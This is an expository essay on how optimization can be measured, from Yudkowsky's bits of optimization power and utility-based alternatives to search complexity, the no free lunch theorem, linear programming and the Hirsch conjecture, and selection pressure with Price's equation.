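Critics find this dependence on knowledge strange. In a discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), one reader argued that nothing would surprise someone who knew everything, so that person would find no optimizers. Altair replied that the measure should use the surprise of someone who assumes there is no optimizer, whatever the person measuring it actually believes. A programmer who knows exactly where an algorithm will end up can still calculate how unlikely that result would be by chance. This answers the objection as stated, but the programmer has to know what "by chance" means for that system. Another reader called finding the right default distribution "the entire problem", which seems about right for a person or a company but is an exaggeration for binary digits or switches.

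### Luck and difficulty

Someone who tosses 20 coins once and gets 20 heads by luck scores 20 bits. One remedy is to score the action instead of the outcome, by averaging the optimization power of all the outcomes it might lead to. A single round of tosses then scores low, and a method that reliably produces 20 heads scores 20. But even a process that just reproduces the baseline averages more than zero. With three equally likely outcomes, the worst scores 0 bits, the middle one 0.58 and the best 1.58, so a random draw averages 0.72.

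The measure also doesn't depend on how a process got its result. The (1+1) algorithm and a program that tries random strings until it finds 20 ones both end with 20 bits, even if one needs thousands of times as many tries. Early readers of Yudkowsky's essay complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials. One compared a climber on a single hill with one that finds the highest of many peaks. The second task seems to take more power, but the scores are the same if the two targets are equally improbable.

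Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on who is searching. A program can now play perfect checkers without apparent struggle, and if easy problems didn't count, it would need no optimization power to do so. He suggested treating impressiveness as a separate and more complicated quantity. This separation is reasonable, but it means that an engineer can't use bits of optimization power to estimate how much computing a task will take.

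In another example from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a person can press one of two buttons. One produces the best possible world, and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, although both take the same effort. A baseline in which the person presses a button at random would fix this, because each result would then have a probability of one half. Likewise, a baseline can make getting a taco in a desert score higher than getting one in Berkeley. But the measure then works only because somebody has built the task's difficulty into the baseline.

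Another reader asked how optimization power differs from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, rather than as bits of optimization in a single domain. Counting bits doesn't measure efficiency, so it has to be assessed separately.

### When a sure gain scores less than a bad gamble

The measure uses only the order of the outcomes. The second-best of three outcomes scores the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A utility function also represents how much better one outcome is than another, and its expected value ranks gambles.

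Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel gave an example in 2023 where the missing information matters. Three outcomes are equally likely in the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the worst and the best.

| | Expected utility | Average optimization power, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.33 | 0.72 |
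| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| Even chance of worst and best | 2 | 0.79 |

The gamble scores highest in bits and the sure gain lowest, although the gamble has a lower expected utility than doing nothing. The gamble scores well because the best outcome is a full bit above the middle one, though its utility is only slightly higher.

Utilities have no natural zero or unit, which is a problem for the obvious repair of putting them into the formula. A person's choices between gambles determine only the ratios of differences in utility, so adding 10 to every utility, or doubling them all, describes the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a method by John Wentworth that turns utilities into bits of description length. Doubling all the utilities doubles the bits, so the unit is still arbitrary.

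The essay also considers subtracting the worst outcome's utility from every utility, then finding the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example above, the best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the total, which gives −log₂(4/7) ≈ 0.81 bits. But an outcome that can't happen shouldn't affect the measure, and adding one with a utility of −1,000 raises the result to 1.58 bits.

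### Six conditions and what satisfies them

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then listed the properties they wanted. Their measure takes a baseline, the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and a utility function. They required that:

- small changes in any of these three change the measure only slightly;
- multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves it unchanged;
- adding the same number to every utility leaves it unchanged;
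- an action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero;
- an action with a higher expected utility always scores higher;
- tossing a coin to choose between two actions scores the average of their scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

They also had a less formal requirement, that the measure be interesting. Shannon's bits reveal things about communication that are hard to see from probabilities alone, and they hoped their measure would do something similar for optimization.

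They proved that the six conditions rule this out, or nearly do. The coin-toss condition requires the measure to be an average of scores attached to individual outcomes. Because the measure has to rise with expected utility, these scores must rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. The condition on unchanged expected utility fixes the zero at the baseline. Only the unit remains free, so every measure that meets the conditions is expected utility on a new scale.

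One such measure divides the gain in expected utility by the standard deviation of utility in the baseline. If utility equals the number of ones in a string of 20 bits, a guaranteed 15 scores 2.2 and a guaranteed 20 scores 4.5. This measure is usable, but it is a familiar statistic and provides no new theory. The proof does not rule out a more revealing unit that depends on both the baseline and the utilities. One could also reject the proof's conditions. One reader asked why a menial job should count as more optimization than a successful armed robbery just because it pays more, when the robbery may be much harder to pull off. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conceded that a measure of difficulty would also be reasonable, but replied that one might want to credit only optimization that is useful to the optimizer.

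Yudkowsky's measure meets only the two conditions on rescaling utilities and the one on coin tosses. It fails the continuity condition because its value jumps when the utility of a slightly worse outcome rises to equal that of the achieved outcome.

### The least disturbance that does as well

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested giving up the coin-toss condition. Garrabrant's measure starts with how far an action moves the world from its baseline, whether or not the change is good. KL divergence can serve as this measure of disturbance. An action then gets credit for the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility:

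OP(action) = min D(p‖q), over all distributions q with at least the action's expected utility

Here p is the baseline. An action that changes a lot for a small gain scores low, because a smaller change would have achieved the same gain. An action that makes things worse than the baseline gets a negative score, whose magnitude is the size of the smallest change that would bring expected utility back up to the baseline's.

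In the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, guaranteeing the middle outcome raises expected utility to 3. Of the distributions with that expected utility, the closest to the baseline gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The divergence between the two is ⅓ × log₂ 2 + ⅓ × log₂ 1 + ⅓ × log₂(2/3), so the guarantee scores about 0.14 bits. The gamble scores −0.02 bits. Both scores now have the right sign, and the baseline scores zero.

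However, the score of a random mix of options is no longer the average of their scores. A fair coin toss between doing nothing and guaranteeing the middle outcome scores 0.03 bits, less than half the average of the two options' scores, 0 and 0.14. Individual outcomes therefore have no scores of their own, much as if information theory had entropy but no surprise for single events. The formula also gives an awkward result for guaranteeing the best outcome, which scores infinitely many bits because D(p‖q) is infinite whenever q assigns zero probability to an outcome that is possible under p. Swapping p and q in the formula for gains would give log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which agrees with Yudkowsky's measure.

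### Whether optimization needs utilities

Altair thinks a measure of optimization shouldn't start from utilities. Optimization, on this view, is a state moving up an ordering, and utilities are necessary only for agents that choose between uncertain prospects. Suppose five states rank from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent in state C may have to choose between a gamble with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and one with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. According to Altair, natural selection and gradient descent involve no such choice. Gradient descent just moves downhill, and natural selection produces mutations, some of which die out.

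The (1+1) algorithm supports Altair's case because it uses only the order of scores, not how much better 20 ones are than 19. Replacing every score with its square would therefore leave each run unchanged.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) replies that the difficulty returns when someone compares two optimizers. An ordering of states is enough to rank an optimizer that alternates between the best and third-best states above one that alternates between the second and fourth best. It isn't enough to rank one that alternates between the best and fourth best against one that alternates between the second and third best. An ordering also can't rank a system that improves steadily against one that gets worse for a while and then overtakes it, unless someone chooses when to compare them. Altair answers that only the final state matters, since anything of lasting value in the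 earlier states should show up in it.

The essay points out that converting ranks into bits using a baseline and then averaging the bits amounts to maximizing a reward, with the bits as the utilities. In the three-outcome example, the bits replace 0, 3 and 4 with 0, 0.58 and 1.58, which makes the gamble look better than the sure gain. An ordering is enough to describe one run of a search with a known result, but averaging over many uncertain runs requires specifying how much better one outcome is than another.

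## What search costs and why structure matters

Bits of optimization power don't measure how much work a search takes. Optimization theory measures that work by counting queries to the objective function or computing steps. The count often stops once the search comes within a chosen distance of the best score, since an exact optimum may be unnecessary or out of reach.

In the earlier example, strings of 20 binary digits are scored by their number of ones. Blind sampling tosses 20 coins for every try and ignores earlier results. A local method starts from a string with ten ones, flips one random digit per try, and keeps the new string if it scores no worse. When k zeros remain, the flip lands on a zero with probability k/20, so the next improvement takes 20/k tries on average. Reaching all ones takes an average of 20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/1, or about 59 tries.

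| Ones wanted | Average tries, blind sampling | Average tries, one flip at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48 | 13 |
| 18 | 4,970 | 29 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 59 |

With 40 digits, blind sampling needs about a trillion tries, while the local method needs about 144 if it starts from 20 ones.

In the hidden-string version, a solver who knows that the score counts matches can do better still. They can query any string, flip 19 of its 20 digits one at a time to see which flips help, work out the last digit from the original score, and name the answer on the 21st query. No solver can always identify the string from four scores, because each score has only 21 possible values. Four scores can therefore distinguish at most 21⁴ = 194,481 strings, and there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities.

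The local method depends heavily on the scoring rule. If strings with exactly 19 ones scored 0 instead of 19, it would get stuck at 18 ones, because every single flip from there lowers the score. The (1+1) algorithm can flip several digits at once, and from there it flips the last two zeros and nothing else about once in 1,000 rounds. This ability makes it slower on the original problem, where it can take up to about 155 rounds on average from a string with ten ones.

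### No free lunch

Flipping one digit at a time works because strings that differ in one digit have similar scores. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method has an advantage when there is no regularity to exploit. Their no free lunch theorem assumes a finite set of options, a finite set of scores, and equal probability for every possible function from options to scores. Any two algorithms that never repeat a query then have the same probability of receiving any given sequence of scores, so their average performance is equal on every measure that depends only on those scores.

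For example, if three options, a, b and c, each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions from options to scores. One algorithm always queries a, b and c in that order. Another queries a first, then b if a scored 1 or c if a scored 0, and then the remaining option.

| Scores of a, b, c | Scores received in fixed order | Scores received in adaptive order |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
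| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The adaptive algorithm finds a 1 sooner when only c scores 1, and later when only b does. Both columns contain each of the eight sequences exactly once. The same is true of any algorithm that never repeats a query, because you can reconstruct the function from the sequence if you know the algorithm. The first query is fixed, its score determines the second query, and so on. Two different functions therefore can't produce the same sequence, so the eight functions produce all eight sequences. On the seven functions that contain a 1, every such algorithm finds one after an average of 11/7, or about 1.57, queries.

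The proof doesn't need all eight functions. In 2001, Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed that if the functions in a set are equally likely, the result holds exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's scores among the options always gives a function in the set. The three functions with a single 1 form such a set, and every algorithm needs two queries on average to find the 1. The functions whose scores never fall from a to c (000, 001, 011 and 111) are not closed under permutation. For the three that contain a 1, an algorithm that starts with c finds a 1 on its first query, while the fixed order takes two queries on average.

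Closed sets are rare. Of the 255 non-empty sets of functions in the toy case, 15 are closed, and the share shrinks towards zero as the number of options grows. Matching a hidden 20-digit string isn't a closed problem, because shuffling the scores at random would almost always destroy the pattern of matches. The needle-in-a-haystack problem, where one hidden string scores 1 and all others score 0, is closed. Every algorithm that never queries the same string twice needs 524,288.5 queries on average to find the needle, so the local method's preference for similar strings doesn't help.

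The theorem rules out only a solver that beats blind search on average over all functions, nearly all of which are noise. Some writers have wrongly taken it to mean that no general problem solver can exist. Specifying an arbitrary assignment of scores from 0 to 20 to the million strings takes about 4.6 million bits, or 576 kilobytes, whereas "count the ones" takes a few words. In 2023, Micah Goldblum and colleagues made a similar reply to the version of the theorem for learning from examples. They argued that real data sets have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can reproduce them, and that neural networks are also biased toward simplicity. Even networks designed for images could compress the labels of unrelated tables of data. If so, a single learner can do well across a very wide range of real problems without doing well on noise.

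The reply has a limit, because a simple function can still be hard to search. The needle function takes only about 20 more bits to describe than "count the ones", to give the needle's position, yet no function is harder to search by queries. To succeed, a solver needs a regularity that it can detect from scores, and a short description doesn't guarantee one. Success always depends on some match between the method and its problems, as the theorem implies, but the match may be loose enough for one method to work on an enormous range of problems.

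### When the solver can read the formula

The no free lunch theorem covers only black-box search. Someone who can read the needle function's formula sees the answer written in it. Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, propose a measure for such open-box problems:

D = min over programs p that solve the problem of [length of p in bits + log₂(running time of p)]

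The program must output a proof that its answer is correct. Otherwise the program "print 1" would count as a solution to one of their examples, maximizing 3x² + x for x between −1 and 1 to a precision of 0.001. The proof for this example is that the slope is zero only at −1/6, so the maximum lies there or at an end of the interval, and of these three points x = 1 gives the highest value.

A program could also check a grid of about 2,000 points. Not counting the grid's setup, this adds about log₂ 2,000, or 11 bits, to a fixed overhead. Storing the position of the answer in the program would typically save those 11 bits of running time but add 11 bits of length. Alpcan and colleagues use this symmetry to justify adding the two terms. Unlike optimization power, the measure captures the trade-off between knowing a lot beforehand and computing a lot afterwards. It is less useful for comparing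 small problems, since the fixed overhead depends on the programming language and can outweigh an 11-bit difference.

Counting the possible answers is often enough to prove that a black-box problem is hard, but proving that an open-box problem is hard takes more than counting. In the problem 3-SAT, the solver is given a logical formula with n variables and must determine whether some assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies it. With only a checker that accepts or rejects complete assignments, the search can take 2ⁿ queries. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that even an algorithm that reads the formula needs at least 2ᶜⁿ time, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI disproved this conjecture, known as the exponential-time hypothesis, in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running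 time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every such c, although its bound is still far above any fixed power of n. The many other hardness results that researchers had derived from the hypothesis have now lost their support.

### Bowls and rugged landscapes

Optimization theorists prefer to start from a class of functions and ask how many queries the hardest function in it requires. Convex functions are the best-understood class. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. Every local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum, and the slope at one point rules out a minimum anywhere on the uphill side.

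In one dimension, a solver can query the slope in the middle of an interval and discard half of it. Twenty queries narrow the position of the minimum to about a millionth of the original interval. With more dimensions, a query at the centre of gravity of the remaining region lets the solver discard at least 37% of its volume. Each further decimal digit of accuracy in the score takes about five queries per dimension, or 100 queries in 20 dimensions. This method needs few queries but many computing steps, because the centre of gravity is hard to compute.

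Each step of gradient descent takes less computation, but the method usually needs more steps. If the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the start is a distance R from the minimum, then after k well-chosen steps the score is at most LR²/(2k) above the best. For L = R = 1, getting within 0.001 takes at most 500 steps. In 1983, Yurii Nesterov found a variant that also uses momentum from the previous step. Its guarantee is 2LR²/(k + 1)², so the same accuracy takes at most 44 steps. When there are many more dimensions than steps, no method that uses only slopes can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. Convergence is faster still if the bowl curves upward by at least some amount everywhere. If its least curvature is a tenth of its greatest, ordinary gradient descent reduces the error by at least 10% per step, so 66 steps reduce it at least a thousandfold.

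None of these rates for gradient descent includes the number of dimensions. Without convexity, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose a solver wants the minimum of a function on a cube with sides of length 1, and knows only that the function changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, where distance means the largest change in any coordinate. Divide each side into ten, which gives 10ⁿ small cubes in n dimensions. If every query returns 0 and one small cube contains no query, the function could still dip to −0.1 at that cube's centre. To guarantee an error below 0.1, the solver must therefore make at least 10ⁿ queries. In 20 dimensions, that would take about 3,000 years at a billion queries per second. This bound is for the worst function in the class. A solver may do much better on a function found in practice, but this kind of smoothness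 isn't enough to guarantee it.

Finding the global optimum is often too hard, but even finding a local optimum, an option that no small change can improve, can take very long. For example, a host might divide guests between two rooms to separate people who dislike each other. The score is the total dislike between guests in different rooms, and the host moves one guest at a time whenever this raises the score. The process must end, because there are finitely many arrangements and the rising score prevents any from recurring. If each pair dislike each other by either one unit or not at all, every move gains at least one unit, so 100 guests settle within 4,950 moves, the number of pairs. But if the amounts of dislike can have many digits, the gains can be tiny compared with the total. Researchers have constructed cases in which every sequence of improving moves from a certain starting arrangement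 to a local optimum is exponentially long. A population that adopts one helpful mutation at a time can also need exponentially many steps to reach a local optimum.

In 1988, David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined a class of such problems called "polynomial local search", or PLS. A problem belongs to PLS if a computer can quickly produce a first option, score any option, and either find a better neighbour or report that there is none. The task is to find any local optimum, and the solver doesn't have to get there by following improving moves. The guest problem is PLS-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Theorists have usually taken this as a sign that no such algorithm exists, but proving it would also settle whether P equals NP, which was still open in late November 2026. What happened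 to the exponential-time hypothesis is a reason to hold the belief loosely.

### Linear programming and the permitted moves

Linear programming shows that the difficulty of a problem can differ greatly from the difficulty of solving it by a particular method. A linear program asks for the highest value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of the same variables, such as limits on a factory's labour and materials. The permitted combinations form a polyhedron, and if there is a best value and the polyhedron has corners, at least one corner attains it. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves along edges from corner to corner and never moves to a worse value. Because the problem is convex, a corner without a better neighbour is a global optimum, but the method can take many steps to reach one.

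The strings of 20 binary digits are the corners of a 20-dimensional cube, and moving along an edge flips one digit. The number of ones in a string is a weighted sum of its digits, with every weight equal to 1. The cube has over a million corners, but its diameter, the largest distance between two corners counted in edges, is only 20. The cube has 40 flat sides, or facets. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that a polyhedron with n facets in d dimensions has a diameter of at most n − d, which is exactly 20 for this cube. Such a bound would have helped explain why the simplex method usually needs few steps.

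Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a counterexample in 43 dimensions, and later work reduced this to 20. The known violations were slight. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, puts the diameter in Santos's family at 1.05(n − d). Smaller counterexamples have been hard to find. A computer search produced 4,091 candidate patterns, the smallest of which could have led to a counterexample in nine dimensions, but Chen and Wiebe (2026), in *Non-realizability of 4091 topological prismatoids*, proved that no convex shape has any of these patterns. For each pattern, they found quantities that would all have to be positive in a convex shape, but whose weighted sum, with positive weights, is always zero.

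Attention had meanwhile moved to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allowed the diameter to grow as any fixed power of n and d. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle it. OpenAI disproved it on 24 November 2026 by constructing polytopes, which are bounded polyhedra, whose diameter grows faster than every fixed power of the number of facets. Huiberts explains that the distances stay that long even if a single step may cross a whole face, provided the face has sufficiently few dimensions.

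Nearly every well-studied rule for choosing the simplex method's next edge already had a known example on which it performs badly, but a better rule might have avoided such examples. The new result excludes that possibility for walks that visit only exact corners. In these polytopes, even the shortest route between some corners is too long, so a rule with perfect foresight would also fail.

On the same day, OpenAI released a fast algorithm for linear programming. Leonid Khachiyan had shown in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but its number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of digits in the input. A strongly polynomial algorithm limits its operations to a bound that depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints, and it must also keep the numbers it works with from becoming too long. In October, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs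 with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still called the existence of such an algorithm an outstanding open question. It also recounted that path-following methods, a well-known alternative to walking along edges that travels through the interior of the polyhedron, can't supply one because they need too many steps on certain families of linear programs. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI's algorithm is deterministic and answers the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems for mathematics.

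Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, adapt an existing method of searching for prices that satisfy hidden upper and lower limits. The method proposes a price for every good and is told whether to move each one up or down. Only the direction for the price that misses its limit by the most has to be correct. The method still finds prices that meet all the limits, in time polynomial in the number of goods and the number of digits in the limits. To remove the dependence on digits in their own problem, Lu and colleagues first replace the input numbers with short whole numbers that preserve the comparisons they need.

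In the game, two players move a token around a network, one trying to raise the long-run average payment and the other to lower it. The algorithm first solves a version in which later payments count for less. It keeps a strategy for each player and calculates what each guarantees, so the true value lies between the two guarantees. Every round at least halves the gap between them. The possible gaps also fall into a limited number of size bands, which limits the number of rounds whatever the payments are. Halving alone wouldn't give this strongly polynomial bound, because the first gap could be vastly larger than the last. The method also handles positions where chance moves the token, but its running time is polynomial only if the number of such positions is fixed.

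Changing the permitted moves can also shorten the walk. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) allows steps in any direction that an edge could take if the constraints kept their slopes but shifted their positions, so a step may cut through the interior. If the polyhedron is defined by m equations in variables that can't be negative, any two corners are connected by a walk of at most about m² log m such steps. The result doesn't provide a fast way to find that walk.

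Short walks don't make a problem easy either. Sanità (2026), in *Polynomial sequences of Simplex pivots on 0/1-polytopes*, points out that short walks that never lower the score have been available since the 1990s for polytopes whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates, as the cube's do. Even there, the simplex method may spend many steps changing its description of a corner without leaving it. The round trips through fifty towns also correspond to the corners of such a polytope, and any two of these corners are at most four edges apart. Finding the shortest trip is still NP-hard, and a solver at one corner has no known quick way to tell which of its enormous number of edges to take.

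The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture will probably change little in practice. Huiberts relays an AI system's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Working simplex programs also don't visit exact corners, because they use rounded arithmetic and often shift the constraints slightly. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time. In the talk *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (2026), Huiberts described taking the assumptions for such proofs from the user manuals of real software.

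## What selection pressure is and how it is measured

The local search in the 20-digit example improves one string at a time, while breeding and natural selection change a whole population. People call the strength of this process selection pressure, but they use the term loosely, in three ways. Ecologists may use it for a cause in the environment, such as a drought or a new predator. Geneticists usually mean the statistical link between a trait and fitness. Breeders and programmers often mean how strict the cutoff is, so keeping one animal in a hundred counts as more pressure than keeping one in two.

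A population can face selection pressure in one of these senses but not in another. A flood that drowns nine voles in ten regardless of their size is very harsh, but it exerts no selection on size. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, imagines voles for which predators favour small bodies and crowding favours large ones. If the two effects cancel, size has no statistical link to fitness, even though both environmental causes are strong. The exact measures all start from the statistical link, and George Price's equation is the most general way to write it.

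### Price's equation

Suppose type i makes up a share qᵢ of a population and has trait value zᵢ. Its relative fitness is wᵢ, where the population average of w is 1, so the share of the next generation that descends from type i is qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ. Let zᵢ′ be the average trait value of those descendants. The population's mean trait then changes by

Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢ′zᵢ gives

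Δz̄ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

Since qᵢ′ − qᵢ = qᵢ(wᵢ − 1), the sum on the left is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. The sum on the right is the average difference between offspring and parent, weighted by the parent's fitness. This is Price's equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Biologists call the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates them with three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper takes the best one, so its relative fitness is 3 and that of the others is 0. Mean quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the selection term is 0.4. If the shopper's rough handling also lowers the quality of every apple by 0.05, the transmission term is −0.05 and the total change is 0.35.

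The trait can be anything with a numerical value. If the trait is squared distance from the mean, a negative covariance shows that selection is reducing the population's spread, even if the mean doesn't change. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes the variance in fitness, which is the starting point of Fisher's fundamental theorem. Colours have no natural numbering, so Mann derives a version of the equation that tracks the share of each type instead of an average.

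The division into two terms is partly a convention. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives an equally exact version, Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz), in which all parents count equally towards the transmission term, including those that leave no offspring. Frank sees uses for both versions. Suppose the shopper handles the chosen apple gently but bruises the other two, lowering z by 0.06 for each. Price's version attributes the whole gain of 0.4 to selection, while Frank's alternative attributes 0.44 to selection and −0.04 to transmission.

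### What an accounting identity is worth

Price's equation follows from definitions alone, so no observation could contradict it, and it predicts nothing without further assumptions. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* concedes that anyone who can calculate the right-hand side already has the data to calculate the left, but it still defends the equation. The equation also can't forecast later generations by itself, because the next step needs a new covariance, which the new mean usually doesn't determine. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* describes assumptions that make such forecasts possible. If there are only two types, the mean determines the share of each, and for a continuous trait one can assume a normal distribution. Frank points out that any other exact description of the change would need equally strong assumptions.

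Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared the Price equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent, which is always true but doesn't help you win. Gardner replies in *Price's equation made clear* that a child learning the game needs to be told this. On this view, the equation defines selection, something no model of a particular population can do. Frank, who believes he was the first to call the equation a mathematical tautology, compares it to other rearrangements in mathematics, which are valuable when they reveal relations that were hard to see.

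Price's equation can separate selection between groups from selection within them. Suppose one group of ten animals has eight altruists, which help others even though this reduces their own reproduction, and a second group of ten has two. In the next generation, the first group has 21 members, 16 of them altruists, and the second has nine members, one of them an altruist. The altruists' share has fallen within both groups, from 80% to 76% and from 20% to 11%, but has risen overall from 50% to 57%. Applying the equation to the groups, and then to the animals within each group, shows how much each kind of selection contributed to the overall change. The faster growth of the first group added 12 percentage points, and the altruists' losses within groups subtracted 5.3.

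Gardner credits the equation with largely settling a long dispute between this account of altruism and one based on helping relatives, by showing that both divide up the same covariance. By contrast, van Veelen argues in *The problem with the price equation* (2020) that careless use of the equation has damaged the study of social evolution.

Van Veelen's objection concerns another form of the selection term, in which the covariance is written as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line of fitness against the trait. The two are equal however badly the line fits, so the slope need not be the trait's effect on fitness. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, simulated 27,500 parents with genetic scores p spread evenly from 0 to 1, each expected to leave 1 + p² offspring. The fitted line had a slope of 0.984, although the true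 formula has no linear term. With this slope, Price's equation still gives the exact change in the population. But the slope depends on the range of scores in the population, and would be only about 0.5 if they were spread between 0 and 0.5.

The same problem affects Hamilton's rule, which states that altruism spreads if rb > c, where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. If b and c are regression slopes fitted to the observed outcomes, the rule can't fail, so van Veelen considers testing it pointless and proposes that biologists instead find out which formula for fitness suits a given trait, then use the matching version of the rule. One reviewer thought the proposal might be a big step towards reconciling the two camps.

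Both sides accept the algebra. The covariance is a sound measure of how much selection took place, which is most of what Gardner claims for it. But the fitted slope can be treated as a constant effect of the trait only if the model fits the data. Even the covariance doesn't establish causation because, as *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes, a trait may raise fitness, fitness may raise the trait, or something else may raise both.

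### From selection to response

Breeders call the selection term the selection differential, S. It is the parents' mean trait value, weighted by how many offspring each leaves, minus the mean of the whole population. Dividing S by the trait's standard deviation gives the selection intensity, which lets breeders compare selection on different traits, such as milk yield and leg length. For a normally distributed trait, the intensity depends only on the share of the population that the breeder keeps. The table also shows the mean number of ones among the strings kept from a very large population of random 20-digit strings.

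| Share kept | Selection intensity | Mean score of kept strings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 11.8 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 13.1 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 13.9 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 15.7 |

Selection intensity rises slowly as the cutoff gets stricter. Keeping one string in a hundred instead of one in ten discards nine-tenths of the strings that the looser cutoff would keep, but raises the mean number of ones by less than two.

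A standard formula for covariance also shows how the loose meanings of selection pressure fit together:

S = (correlation of trait and fitness) × (standard deviation of fitness) × (standard deviation of trait)

If one string in five survives and each survivor leaves five offspring, relative fitness is 5 for a fifth of the strings and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is 2. When the survivors are the 20% with the most ones, the correlation between relative fitness and number of ones is about 0.7. The number of ones has a standard deviation of 2.24, so S, the product of these three figures, is about 3.1. If the survivors are instead chosen at random, relative fitness has the same standard deviation, but the expected correlation is zero, and so is the expected S.

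The effect on the next generation also depends on heritability, written h², which is the share of the trait's variance that comes from differences parents pass on. The breeder's equation is

R = h²S

where R, the response, is the change in the mean from one generation to the next. It follows from Price's equation. Split each parent's trait into a part g that it passes on and a part e that it doesn't, such as the effect of a good diet. The selection term is then Cov(w, g) + Cov(w, e). The offspring lose e, so the transmission term is −Cov(w, e), and only Cov(w, g) remains. This equals h²S if fitness depends on the trait itself, whether a given animal owes its value to g or to e.

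In the 20-digit example, offspring copy their digits exactly, so heritability is 1. A breeder who keeps the top 20% gets an S of about 3.1 and offspring with a mean score of about 13.1. If diet adds as much variance to the score as the digits do, heritability falls to one half. The scores are more spread out, so S rises to about 4.4, but the offspring mean rises by only about 2.2.

Recombination, the mixing of genes from different parents, doesn't change the offspring's mean in this example, but it increases the gains from later rounds. The surviving strings have a standard deviation of only about 1.1. If each digit of an offspring comes from a randomly chosen survivor, the offspring's standard deviation is about 2.1, nearly as high as in the original population. Two more rounds with the same cutoff then raise the mean to 16.0 and then 18.4. If the offspring are exact copies of single survivors,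 those rounds raise the mean only to 14.7 and then 15.9, because three rounds of copying only pick out the best 0.8% of the original strings.

In wild animals, the response to selection can differ greatly from what the breeder's equation predicts. In *The 'algebra of evolution'*, a study of a wild bird population, relative survival increased by 0.108 for each standard deviation of body mass, but the corresponding slope for the inherited part of body mass was −0.025. One explanation is that birds with plenty of food are both heavier and more likely to survive, but their offspring don't inherit the food. The estimates were uncertain enough that the data did not quite rule out equal slopes. *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* reports a similar mismatch in Atlantic salmon. Larger females had more offspring, with a slope of 0.23, and body size was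 heritable, but the fish did not evolve to be larger.

### Direct and indirect selection

A selection differential can also mislead readers about which trait matters. In Darwin's wolf example, where long legs are an advantage, suppose body weight makes no difference to survival but wolves with longer legs tend to be heavier. The survivors will be heavier than average, so weight will have a positive S.

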